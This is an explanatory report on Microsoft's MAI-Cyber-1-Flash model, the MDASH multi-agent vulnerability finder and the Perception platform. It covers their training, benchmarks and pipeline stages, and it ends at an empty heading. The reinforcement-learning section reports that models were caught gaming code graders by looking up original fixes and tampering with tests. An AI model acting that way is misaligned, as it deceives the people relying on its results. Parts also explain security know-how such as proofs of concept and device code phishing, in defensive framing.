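# Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash security model, the MDASH vulnerability finder and the Perception agent platform

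## What Microsoft released in July 2026

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a language model that Microsoft trained to find and repair security flaws in software. The company released it on 27 July 2026 at an event in San Francisco. According to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers*, it was the first security model Microsoft had trained in-house. The model handles most of the tasks in MDASH (multi-model agentic scanning harness), a system of more than 100 AI agents that searches source code for flaws, checks whether they are real and helps to fix them. On the same day, Microsoft announced Project Perception, a broader platform of agents for security teams that uses MDASH's findings. The platform has been called Microsoft Perception since November.

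### Vulnerabilities, proofs and agents

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to make a program do something it should not. Many begin as ordinary coding mistakes. Suppose a program at a public library's front desk asks each visitor for a name. The programmer has set aside 16 bytes of memory for the name, one per character. The next byte records whether the visitor works there, with zero meaning no and any other value meaning yes. The program copies whatever the visitor types into memory without checking its length. If someone types 17 characters, the last one overwrites the staff byte with a nonzero value, so the program treats the visitor as a librarian and opens everyone's borrowing records. A name of several thousand characters would overwrite far more memory and probably crash the program. Adding one line of code to reject names longer than 16 characters would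 fix the flaw.

The 17-character name is a proof of concept, an input that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it. Proofs of concept matter because many of the flaws people suspect when reading code turn out to be harmless. For example, another part of the library's program might already cut every name off at 16 characters, in which case the unchecked copy would be untidy but safe.

Vulnerabilities in widely used products usually get a CVE (short for "common vulnerabilities and exposures"), a publicly numbered record that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. For example, Microsoft's engineers used MDASH to find CVE-2026-33824, a flaw in a Windows service that sets up encrypted network connections. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), an attacker could trigger the flaw on machines with the relevant settings using two packets of data and no password, which could then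 lead to running code with some of the highest privileges on the system. Microsoft publishes its regular security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, which the industry calls Patch Tuesday.

An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes several steps by itself to complete a task. A plain chatbot could comment on a page of the library's code if someone pasted it in, while an agent could open the source files, search for every place that handles a name, run the program, type in 17 characters and look at what happens.

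A harness is the software around one or more models that assigns tasks, supplies tools and checks results. For the library's program, a harness might assign one agent to look for unchecked copies, a second to argue that no visitor could reach the copy the first agent found, and a third to build an input that tests whether a visitor could. The harness also determines which model each agent runs on, so a company that scans a lot of code has a reason to want a cheap model for the routine steps.

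### How the parts fit together

MDASH came first, built by Microsoft's Autonomous Code Security team. Several members of the team had come from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a $29.5 million competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Their winning entry found and patched real flaws in open-source software without human help. When Microsoft announced MDASH in May, it argued that the lasting advantage lay in the system around the model rather than in any single model. The team had therefore designed that system so that engineers could test a new model against the current ones by changing one setting.

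The July release used that design. Until then, Microsoft's best configuration of MDASH had run on three OpenAI models. The new one uses MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for most of the work and one of the OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, for the hardest cases. In *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Hayete Gallot, who runs its security business, say the small model handles up to 90% of tasks. These include finding possible flaws, validating them, sorting them by urgency and writing patches, according to Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card*.

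Microsoft built a small model mainly to reduce costs. David Weston, who leads AI security at the company, told Axios that it wanted to make scanning large collections of code cheaper. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave another reason when she told the news site Cybersecurity Dive that a model built on Microsoft's own data and expertise should be better suited to reasoning over that data and working with the company's products.

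Perception covers much more than source code. Security teams also sort alerts, trace how intruders got in and close off the accounts or machines they reached. Perception has red agents that look for ways in, blue agents that investigate attacks and green agents that reduce exposure. *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, the Microsoft post that launched the platform, includes a diagram of these agents in a stack of six layers. The bottom layer is signals from devices, accounts and cloud services. Above these are, in order, a continuously updated picture of the organisation, the models, a harness, the agents and "actuators", the connections to other security products that carry out an agent's decisions.

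MAI-Cyber-1-Flash belongs to the models layer, where its first job is finding vulnerabilities in code. Microsoft said that Perception would soon use it for work beyond software vulnerabilities. Suleyman and Gallot write that MDASH's code scanning "feeds" Perception. Neither post explains what passes between the two systems, but a security team would have reason to want them connected. The flaw in the library's program is far more urgent if the program runs on a machine that anyone on the internet can reach, which a code scanner alone cannot determine.

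Microsoft also announced a research unit for AI security and a red-teaming alliance at the event, according to CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026). The unit, FORGE Labs, is under Microsoft's vice president of security research, Taesoo Kim. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The alliance, EXTRA, has begun with unrestricted grants to 18 university laboratories on six continents, and Microsoft plans to add a network of outside specialists in particular attacks, languages and regions.

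### Timeline

- **12 May 2026:** Microsoft announces MDASH, which its own engineers and a small set of customers are already using.
- **2 June:** Microsoft (2026) presents MDASH to developers at its Build conference.
- **27 July:** Microsoft announces MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and Project Perception.
- **3 August:** Public previews of the model and of Perception begin.
- **13 August:** Microsoft clarifies what its scores on the CyberGym benchmark measure.
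- **8 September:** MDASH reaches Microsoft's cloud for US agencies, as Phillips (2026), in *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*, announced.
- **17 November:** Perception becomes generally available, and Microsoft announces a successor model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash.

Perception's Recon Agent and four blue team agents became generally available in November, according to *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026). Integrations and a feature called vulnerability shielding were still in preview.

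The July configuration will soon be out of date. From mid-December, a successor model will automatically replace the existing one in MDASH for eligible customers, according to *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), a summary of the announcement by the software directory TrustList. The new model can process one million tokens (word fragments) at a time, four times the limit of version 1.1 of the first model, so it can keep more of a codebase in view during a long investigation. Microsoft reports that it completed 92.3% of the tasks Microsoft counted on CyberGym-E2E, a test of vulnerability discovery, compared with 91.5% for a larger rival that used half the reasoning budget. Microsoft excluded 92 of the benchmark's 905 tasks because they overlapped with the model's training data.

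### Why Microsoft says it built them

Microsoft justifies the release by arguing that AI has made attacks cheaper and faster. Suleyman and Gallot write that "the cost of finding a flaw collapses", so companies can no longer scan their code occasionally and patch it eventually. Attackers have the economic advantage because they need only one weakness in a growing mass of code, while defenders have to look for all of them. Defenders also have to keep looking, so the price of running a model matters more to them than it would for a single search. Suleyman and Gallot call this price the real constraint on defence.

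At the launch, Gallot said that attackers first used AI as an aid, then had it operate their attacks, and now let it attack autonomously, CIO Dive reported. Weston told Axios, "We're not going to let the attackers have all the productivity increase." Google and Cisco had made similar announcements within the previous week, and ITPro's *It delivers world-class performance at 50 percent of the cost* traces the rush into security products to Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic.

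Microsoft's most striking figures on attack speed came with the release of Perception in November. They concern EvilTokens, a phishing kit that criminals can rent to trick people into giving access to their accounts. Microsoft (2026) wrote that a campaign using the kit took roughly fourteen days a year earlier. More recently, its threat intelligence team watched comparable activity finish in 85 minutes and grow from 10 targeted users to 3,000. By these figures, the later activity was more than 200 times as fast.

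EvilTokens relies on device code phishing, which abuses a legitimate way of signing in. When typing a password on a device is awkward, as on a television, the device can show a short code that the owner enters on a phone or computer to approve it. Microsoft explains that in the attack, the criminal starts the sign-in and sends the code to the victim in a convincing message. The victim enters the code and unknowingly approves the criminal's session, so the criminal never needs the password. WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, notes that the messages often pose as invoices, shared documents or calendar invitations. It also mentions a March 2026 campaign that targeted more than 340 organisations in several countries.

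Outside reporting covers how the kit works and how widely criminals use it, but the fourteen days and the 85 minutes are Microsoft's own observations, published in a post that promotes its product. The comparison also doesn't specify when either period starts. Microsoft says elsewhere that attackers typically check whether an email address is active 10 to 15 days before they send the phishing message. If the fourteen days include that check and the 85 minutes do not, much of the apparent speed-up comes from the difference in starting points. EvilTokens exploits people's trust in a sign-in page, not a coding mistake, so its speed is a reason to want something like Perception. But it has little bearing on whether software flaws have become cheaper to find, which is the argument for MDASH and its model.

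Other sources offer better evidence for that argument. CIO Dive reports that in May, Google's threat intelligence group described hackers who had used AI to develop a working exploit for a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix yet. The hackers intended to use it on a large scale, and the researchers warned the software's developer in time to prevent a larger attack. A month earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to prepare for a wave of urgent updates as AI helped people find more flaws. The Record (2026) recalled that warning in June, when Microsoft shipped its largest Patch Tuesday up to that point. By then, Microsoft had issued more CVEs in 2026 than in all of 2018.

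In March, Microsoft's monthly release fixed fewer than 100 vulnerabilities. By November the figure had passed 1,000 by the company's own count, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026). Counts like these mostly cover flaws that defenders and researchers found, so they don't measure how many attackers found first. They are consistent with the view that finding flaws has become much easier, and there is no obvious reason why only defenders would benefit.

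### What Microsoft claims for the release

Microsoft said that MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash beats its rivals on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI system must reproduce known vulnerabilities. The headline score was 96%, but the clarification of 13 August shows that its meaning depends on what counts as a success. Microsoft also said that the combination costs half as much to run, which depends on what it is compared with and how much of the work the small MAI-Cyber-1-Flash model does.

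The third claim, that Perception lets organisations defend themselves at the speed of AI attacks, is the hardest to check because no single score measures it. It is also in tension with Microsoft's assurance that humans remain "firmly in control", since an agent that needs a person's approval can act only as fast as that person responds. Weston partly conceded this at the launch, telling Axios that customers would come to trust the agents gradually and that Microsoft still had to "earn the right" to make them more autonomous.

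## How MAI-Cyber-1-Flash was built and what it can do alone

Microsoft built MAI-Cyber-1-Flash by training MAI-Code-1-Flash, its small model for programmers, further on security tasks. It had made MAI-Code-1-Flash from a compressed, partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1, a large general model for reasoning, mathematics and programming. Microsoft released the coding model on 2 June 2026 and the security model eight weeks later.

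### Why a model with 137 billion parameters is cheap to run

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to calculate each new token. According to Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), the model has 137 billion parameters, but a design called mixture of experts lets it use only 5 billion for any one token.

Most language models pass each token through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part lets the token use information from earlier tokens. In the library's program, for example, attention could connect the line that copies a visitor's name to a much earlier line that set aside 16 bytes for it. The feed-forward part, which usually holds most of the parameters, then processes each token separately. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward part.

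A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that part with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer combines their results. In MAI-Thinking-1, each such layer has 512 experts and runs 8 per token, according to Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The model has about one trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. Microsoft hasn't said how many experts its two smaller models have.

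As a rule of thumb, a model performs one multiplication and one addition per token for each active parameter. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash therefore needs about 10 billion operations per token, compared with 70 billion for MAI-Thinking-1 and 274 billion for a dense model with 137 billion parameters.

All the experts still have to be in memory, because the router may choose any of them for the next token. Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* recommends a computer with more than 120 gigabytes of memory for a closely related model with 138 billion parameters. A cloud provider can spread the cost of that memory over many customers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) at first mistook the active parameter counts of Microsoft's new models for their full size, and later published a correction.

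Even the number of operations doesn't fully determine how long the computation takes, since tokens also have to move between experts on different chips. Microsoft AI compared MAI-Thinking-1's design, which alternates expert layers with dense ones, with designs that had experts in every layer. The designs performed about equally well for the same amount of arithmetic, but the alternating one reached the same quality in 73% to 82% of the training time.

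MAI-Cyber-1-Flash accepts and produces only text, so it can read source code and logs but not screenshots. It can process up to 256,000 tokens at once (its context length), or about 25,000 lines of code at around ten tokens per line. That is enough for a modest program but far too little for an operating system. MAI-Thinking-1 reduces the computation needed for long inputs by having only every sixth attention layer process the whole text, while the others process just the last 512 tokens.

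### From a general model to a coding model

MAI-Thinking-1 began with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens, 54.6% of them code. The collection had 7.4 trillion distinct tokens of code, which were used 2.2 times on average. A shorter phase called mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens from the same sources, filtered for quality and weighted further towards science and mathematics. It also lengthened the context from about 16,000 tokens to 256,000.

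The two models' training diverged at this point. MAI-Thinking-1 then had long reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason through problems before answering. MAI-Code-1-Flash started from the mid-training version, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), so it inherited the knowledge of code but not the later training in reasoning.

The card doesn't explain how a model with a trillion parameters led to one with 137 billion. The best clue is in Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026), which gives the starting point for the coding model's August update as a "compressed 5B-active-parameter" version of MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) also lists "Mid-training RKLD synthetic data". RKLD usually stands for reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one model's predictions differ from another's. Engineers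 often train a small model to imitate a large one by minimising this difference. Microsoft may have shrunk MAI-Thinking-1 this way, but it hasn't described the method.

Microsoft then trained the compressed model to write software in three stages:

- **Fine-tuning on examples:** A short round of training on selected examples taught the model to follow instructions and use the right formats.
- **Synthetic tasks:** The model trained on about 2 million artificial tasks for agents, starting with simple ones and moving on to more complex ones.
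- **Reinforcement learning:** The model practised in more than 150,000 software environments.

MAI-Code-1-Flash was a strong coding model for its size. It solved 51.2% of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects, compared with 35.2% for Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. MAI-Thinking-1, which has seven times as many active parameters, scored 52.8%, although Microsoft tested it in a different harness.

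A small model saves less money if it needs more tokens to finish a task. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) advertises "up to 60% fewer tokens" than Claude Haiku 4.5, thanks to training that matches the length of the work to the difficulty of the task. That figure comes from SWE-Bench Verified. On SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder test, the saving was only 6%.

### Training on code that runs

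In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Judging the attempts is often the hard part, but with software, a computer can do much of it by running the code. It can do this in an executable environment, which is a self-contained copy of a program.

Microsoft AI describes how it built such environments for MAI-Thinking-1. It began with 102 million pull requests, or proposed changes to software, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It kept the 4.87 million that met conditions such as changing both the code and its tests and linking to a reported issue. An AI agent then tried to build a working copy of each program as it stood before the change, and succeeded for 2.08 million. The team then checked that the tests could distinguish the broken version from the repaired one, which left 265,617 usable environments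 from 94,044 projects.

In each environment, the model reads a description of the problem, edits files and runs commands. When it finishes, a grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of them failed before the real fix and should now pass. Others passed all along and should still pass, so a repair that breaks something else doesn't count as a success.

The model typically attempts each problem 128 times, and training compares the attempts with one another. If R is the reward for one attempt, the training signal A for that attempt is:

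A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt gets a signal of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58, ignoring smaller adjustments such as a penalty for length. Training raises the probability of the steps in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones. If all the attempts passed or all failed, there would be nothing to compare, so the team kept only problems with a pass rate between 10% and 80%.

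When a program calculates the reward, a model can earn it by cheating. Microsoft AI caught models searching the internet for the original fix, looking for it in the project's saved history and tampering with the tests. So it restricted internet access, deleted later versions from the history and restored the test files before grading. The same problem would arise in security training, because the fixes for many known vulnerabilities are public and a model that looks one up does not learn how to find the flaw.

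### What the security training added

For the final step, Microsoft trained MAI-Code-1-Flash on four types of security work, according to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026):

- preparing a codebase so that a system can build and examine it
- scanning it for vulnerabilities
- writing proofs of concept
- writing patches.

Some of these tasks were synthetic, meaning AI generated them. Microsoft combined them with reinforcement learning in what it calls "real-world executable security environments". It chose this material because general datasets contain few examples of finding, checking and repairing flaws.

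Microsoft doesn't give the number of security environments or the exact rewards. Proofs of concept and patches can both be checked automatically, as Chin, Kim and colleagues explain in *OSS-CRS* (2026), a paper on systems that find and repair flaws without human help. A proof of concept succeeds if it makes the program crash or sets off a built-in error detector. A patch succeeds if, after a rebuild, the same input no longer does so and the program still passes its ordinary tests. In the library's program, a grader could reward the model for a name that causes a crash, and then for a repair that stops the crash while letting visitors with short names sign in. Scanning is harder to reward by itself because it produces only suspected flaws.

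The security stage was probably short. Microsoft finished training the coding model in May and released the security model on 27 July. Unless the security work began before the coding model was finished, the specialised training, safety training and testing together took less than three months.

### What is in the training data

Microsoft put the total training data in the largest category on its disclosure form, "more than 10 trillion tokens". Nearly all of that data went into training the earlier models. The sources include public GitHub code, Wikipedia, books, licensed collections and web pages that Microsoft's Bing crawler gathered between February 2024 and December 2025. Microsoft took pull requests and commits (saved changes) from GitHub as well as finished files, so the model could learn how programmers change code over time. The data summaries for the coding model and the security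 model are almost identical apart from the security tasks.

Microsoft also used prompts from people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, unless they had opted out. It used these prompts and their context as starting points for reinforcement learning and to help train a separate model that scores answers. Microsoft says it filtered out identifying information, images and safety-sensitive content. The model wrote its own answers to the prompts, and Microsoft didn't train it to copy Copilot's answers.

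Microsoft advertises the coding model as trained on clean data and "without distillation from third-party models", meaning that it didn't learn by imitating another company's AI. Both claims need some qualification. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 to label data, judge its quality and write descriptions of public code. If those descriptions went into the training data, the model learned from some text that OpenAI's models wrote. As for clean data, Willison hoped Microsoft had avoided unlicensed material, but he concluded from the technical report that its models have the same licensing problems as other large language models, because Microsoft also trained them on a crawl of the public web.

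The larger gap is between the data summary and Microsoft's marketing. Suleyman and Gallot call data "our deepest advantage" and cite "trillions of daily signals" from accounts, devices, cloud services and networks. They also claim an unmatched record of real exploits and repairs. The product page, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, also cites "decades of security history".

None of this appears in the data summary. Microsoft listed GitHub Copilot as the only one of its other products that had supplied user data for training, and said it had used no sources outside the form's categories. If these answers are accurate, the model didn't learn from Microsoft's security alerts, sign-in records or network traffic.

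The summary may be incomplete because, according to the model card, Microsoft also used internal safety training data, which the summary doesn't list separately. Microsoft also doesn't specify where the security tasks came from, and its engineers may have based some of them on past flaws in its products. The company's experience could also have shaped MDASH rather than the model. Suleyman and Gallot write partly about the future, describing a cycle in which defenders' results help train better models. But Microsoft says it isn't collecting new training data for this model and won't train it continuously.

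MAI-Cyber-1-Flash could be good at scanning source code without sign-in records, which would do little to help a model notice an unchecked copy. The records would be much more useful for investigating attacks, which Microsoft wants the model to do in Perception. Given this omission, the summary offers little support for the advantage that Forrester's Allie Mellen expected from a model built on Microsoft's own data.

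### How the model performs without MDASH

Microsoft tested MAI-Cyber-1-Flash by itself on four public benchmarks, using a simple harness that let the model type commands, and published no other models' scores alongside the results. Microsoft's model card for MAI-Code-1-Flash doesn't include scores on these benchmarks, so there is no direct way to tell how much the security training helped.

**CVEBench** tests whether an agent can exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications to do damage, rather than just show that they exist. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored 0.314. Since 31.4% of the benchmark's 40 tasks isn't a whole number, the score is probably an average over several attempts or settings.

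**CyberSecEval4** is a collection of security tests, and Microsoft reports scores for two of its parts. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason et al., 2025) introduced both to test models on the work of a security operations team. The model scored 0.553 on Threat Intelligence, where it answers questions about published reports on attackers and their methods, and 0.33 on Malware Analysis, where it interprets records of what a malicious program did when run in isolation.

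Both parts use multiple-choice questions that can have several correct answers. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to score them. Exact matching gives credit only for choosing all the correct options and no others. The Jaccard score gives partial credit by dividing the number of correct options chosen by the number of options that are correct, chosen or both. If A and C are correct and a model picks A, C and D, it gets 0 by exact matching and 0.67 by Jaccard. Microsoft doesn't specify which method it used, and a score of 0.33 would be a better result under exact matching.

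The Threat Intelligence reports come as images of pages, which a text-only model can't read, so Microsoft presumably gave the model extracted text. Its long context helps in Malware Analysis, where a full question can run to 128,000 tokens. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* skipped that part because its models were trained on at most 8,000 tokens at a time.

**CRSBench** tests systems that find and repair software flaws. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored 0.651, its best result. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the benchmark contains 315 vulnerabilities, 123 in C or C++ programs and 192 in programs for the Java platform. Some are past flaws in real software, and others are artificial.

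OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* provides a rough comparison. The foundation tried ordinary fuzzers, programs that feed software many varied inputs until something breaks, on 304 of the vulnerabilities. They found 80, or 26%. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 74 of those 80, plus others. Systems had eight hours to find flaws and could spend up to $30 on language models per trial.

The benchmark covers both finding and fixing flaws, but Microsoft gives a single number for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, 0.651, with the unexplained note "POV=1200". POV stands for proof of vulnerability, another term for a proof of concept. The 1,200 might be a number of proofs or a time limit in seconds. If 0.651 is the share of flaws found, the model did far better than the fuzzers.

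Microsoft's security researchers also have close ties to this benchmark. According to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), its tasks combine AI Cyber Challenge problems with new ones by Team Atlanta. Several members of that team went on to build MDASH. Chin and colleagues, whose software runs the systems under test, include two Microsoft employees, one of them Taesoo Kim, the head of FORGE Labs. A good score here is therefore weaker evidence than one on a test with no such connection, though these ties don't mean that the model trained on the answers.

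The most striking result was a score of zero in all three categories of **ExploitGym**. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives a proof of concept and must turn it into an attack that runs its own code. In the library's program, that would mean turning a long name that crashes the program into one that takes over the computer. To succeed, the agent must retrieve a hidden value that it could reach only by running code without permission. A separate AI judge then checks that it used the intended flaw.

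The researchers gave leading models two hours per task, with standard defences switched off. The table also includes Microsoft's result for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, but Microsoft doesn't say whether it used the same time limit and settings.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | Browser engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
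| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros could mean that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash could not write these attacks, that it refused to, or both. Microsoft tested the version it released, whose safety training discourages offensive work. Wang and colleagues switched off the filters that companies place around their models, but the models could still refuse because of their training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23. When the researchers turned OpenAI's usual filters back on for GPT-5.5, its score fell from 120 to zero, so a highly capable model can score zero on this test.

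Lack of ability probably still explains much of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash's failure to solve any ExploitGym tasks. The model did exploit some web applications in CVEBench, so its safety training doesn't block all such work. The ExploitGym tasks are also extremely hard, and several much more expensive models solved fewer than 2% of them. A model with 5 billion active parameters might well have solved none even if it had tried every one. Microsoft could settle the question by counting refusals or testing a version from before the safety training, but the model card includes neither result.

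A failure to write attacks matters less for MDASH than it might seem, because ExploitGym supplies the proof of concept at the start, whereas MDASH has to produce one. CyberGym tests the ability to produce a proof of concept more directly, but Microsoft's 96% score on it is for all of MDASH, including GPT-5.4. The model card has no CyberGym score for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone.

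## How MDASH turns source code into proven vulnerabilities

MDASH builds on what some of its engineers learned as members of Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems searched 53 software projects for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up.

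### What carried over from the competition

Team Atlanta combined many independent methods. Its system had several modules that looked for flaws and passed promising inputs to one another, as well as eight patching agents with different designs. The team considered a technique worth adding if it found something the others missed. MDASH follows the same principle with its many agents and models, then merges their results.

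The competition also awarded up to six points for a patch and up to two for a proof of concept, and it lowered the score for inaccurate submissions. Reliability mattered just as much. Zhang and colleagues, who include Taesoo Kim of Microsoft's FORGE Labs, found that Team Atlanta built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. They concluded that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The win is therefore stronger evidence of good engineering than of a better way to find flaws.

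In *From research to reality*, an interview Microsoft published at the July launch, Kim said the competition had influenced everything his team had done at Microsoft. Team Atlanta had used more than 100 billion tokens on one OpenAI model alone.

Microsoft's own code was harder to work with than the competition's projects, which came with build tools and small test programs for feeding the software inputs. Those projects were also open source, so language models had probably seen much of their code in training. Windows code is private and has its own rules for things like how parts of the system share memory. False alarms also waste engineers' time at Microsoft, because an engineer has to investigate every report.

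### From source code to suspected flaws

MDASH works in five stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What MDASH does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Source code and the history of changes to it | Indexes the code and looks for places where an attacker's data could enter | An index, a threat model and a list of code to examine |
| Scan | The code to examine | Runs "auditor" agents that look for flaws | Suspected flaws, each with a hypothesis and evidence |
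| Validate | Suspected flaws | Runs "debater" agents that argue for and against each one | Findings that survived the debate |
| Dedupe | Surviving findings | Groups reports of the same flaw | One finding per flaw |
| Prove | Distinct findings | Builds inputs and runs the program on them | Proofs of concept |

The preparation determines what information the later agents have. In the earlier library program, the box where visitors type their names is an entry point for untrusted data, while a settings file that only the head librarian can edit is a much less likely target. MDASH also builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. An agent can use it to trace a path from the name box to the unchecked copy, even if they are in different files.

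Kim said that ordinary program-analysis tools make such maps far more quickly and cheaply than a language model, which would have to read all the code. MDASH therefore puts the tools' results in a database that its agents can search when needed.

In the scan stage, most auditors look for one narrow type of flaw. Kim explained that a coding agent told only to find bugs wastes time working out what counts as a bug. Listing every type of flaw in one long prompt doesn't help much, because the model gets distracted. It does better when asked for something specific, such as flaws similar to a particular past vulnerability.

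Microsoft creates these specialists by studying past CVEs and their patches. It compares the flaws its agents can find with those that occur in real software, then uses a research agent to design new auditors for the flaws its agents miss. Adding an auditor doesn't require changes to the others.

A general-purpose auditor also runs on every scan. According to Microsoft's interview with Kim, it catches more than half of all bugs, although these are relatively shallow. The specialists look for the flaws it would miss. Running all of them on every project would be wasteful, so by June Microsoft had added a step that skips the clearly irrelevant ones. For example, it would skip an auditor for Windows kernel flaws when scanning the library's program.

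Kim also said that while the two groups were developing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, his team gave Microsoft AI a dataset of past scans of internal projects and helped design the model's reinforcement learning environments. The model's public data summary doesn't mention these scans. If Microsoft trained the model on them, the model did learn from some of the company's own security work.

### Why the agents argue

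Auditors report only suspected flaws, so debaters in the validate stage argue over whether an attacker could reach each one and whether exploiting it would do harm.

Kim's team modelled the debate on its experience of reporting bugs to developers, who often respond at first that the program is behaving as intended. One debater plays a defensive developer and looks for reasons why the report is wrong. Another plays an exploit writer and argues that the flaw is worth fixing. If they can't agree, a majority vote decides. MDASH can also mark a disputed finding as less certain, so that later stages spend more effort checking it.

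Microsoft says that disagreement between models is itself a signal, explaining that a finding becomes more credible when a debater tries to refute it and fails. The better the debater is at spotting false alarms, the more a failed refutation adds to the finding's credibility.

In a hypothetical scan, the auditors report 100 suspected flaws, of which 10 are real. A debater refutes 81 of the 90 false alarms and wrongly rejects two real flaws, leaving 17 findings, of which 8, or 47%, are real. If the debater had the same blind spots as the auditors, and refuted only 27 false alarms while still rejecting two real flaws, 71 findings would remain and 11% would be real. MDASH can reduce the risk of shared blind spots by using a separate model as an independent critic. Microsoft hasn't published the debaters' error rates, so outsiders can't calculate how much the debate helps.

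In the example, both debaters also rejected two real flaws. This is a drawback of the debate stage, because engineers never see the findings that MDASH drops there.

### Removing duplicates and building proofs

The auditors work independently and report as much as they can, so several may describe the same flaw in different ways. In the library's program, one might report that a long name overwrites memory, and another that a visitor can become a librarian. Comparing the wording of these reports might not show that they match. One way MDASH matches findings is to group them by the patch that would fix them. A single check on the length of the name would fix both problems, so MDASH counts them as one.

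Four of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, including Team Atlanta, used the same idea to avoid submitting several patches for one flaw. Duplicates can be a serious problem for an automated system. Zhang and colleagues report that one finalist's system generated more than 1,200 proofs of concept for a single vulnerability, then ran out of resources and crashed.

In the prove stage, an agent tries to build an input that triggers the flaw. The input has to make the program run the faulty code under the conditions that cause it to fail. Kim gave the example of a PDF viewer, where the proof would be a PDF file that crashes the viewer when someone opens it. A developer can open the file and see the crash without trusting the agents' reasoning.

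Some memory errors don't cause an obvious crash. To catch these in C and C++ programs, MDASH can use AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and stops it when it uses memory incorrectly. It also reports where the error happened, which makes it easier to fix.

Many types of flaw aren't suited to this sort of proof, and Microsoft says MDASH builds triggering inputs only where the type of flaw allows it. Kim named two types that remain difficult for AI agents in general. One is side channels, in which a program leaks secrets indirectly, for example through its response time. The other is code that departs from a formal specification in a way that makes it insecure.

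A crash also doesn't show what an attacker could achieve, so "proven" means that the flaw exists and some input can reach it, not that anyone has built a working attack from it. Kim said his team was working on generating full exploits automatically.

### What plugins add

General-purpose models have little information about the internal rules of private software. MDASH lets engineers supply it through plugins, which can describe, for example, how a component uses locks or what order its messages should arrive in. The Windows team used a plugin to connect its own code analysis database.

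Microsoft's main example is a plugin for the Common Log File System (CLFS), the part of Windows that programs use to keep reliable logs of their activity. An attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in CLFS with a malformed log file. But CLFS checks each file's structure first and rejects most malformed files before they reach the faulty code. An agent that doesn't know the format can correctly suspect a flaw and still be unable to prove it.

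The CLFS plugin contains the missing knowledge of how the file is laid out, in what order CLFS checks its blocks, and how the driver's internal state changes as it reads them. Given a suspected flaw, the plugin helps construct a log file that passes the checks and reaches the suspect code. Microsoft partly credits the plugin for the number of past CLFS flaws that MDASH found again in a test.

Someone who understands the component has to write the plugin, so a company with little security expertise may get weaker results on unusual private software than Microsoft got on Windows. Microsoft says that plugins continue to work when a customer changes models, so the customer doesn't have to rewrite them.

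### How MDASH found CVE-2026-33824

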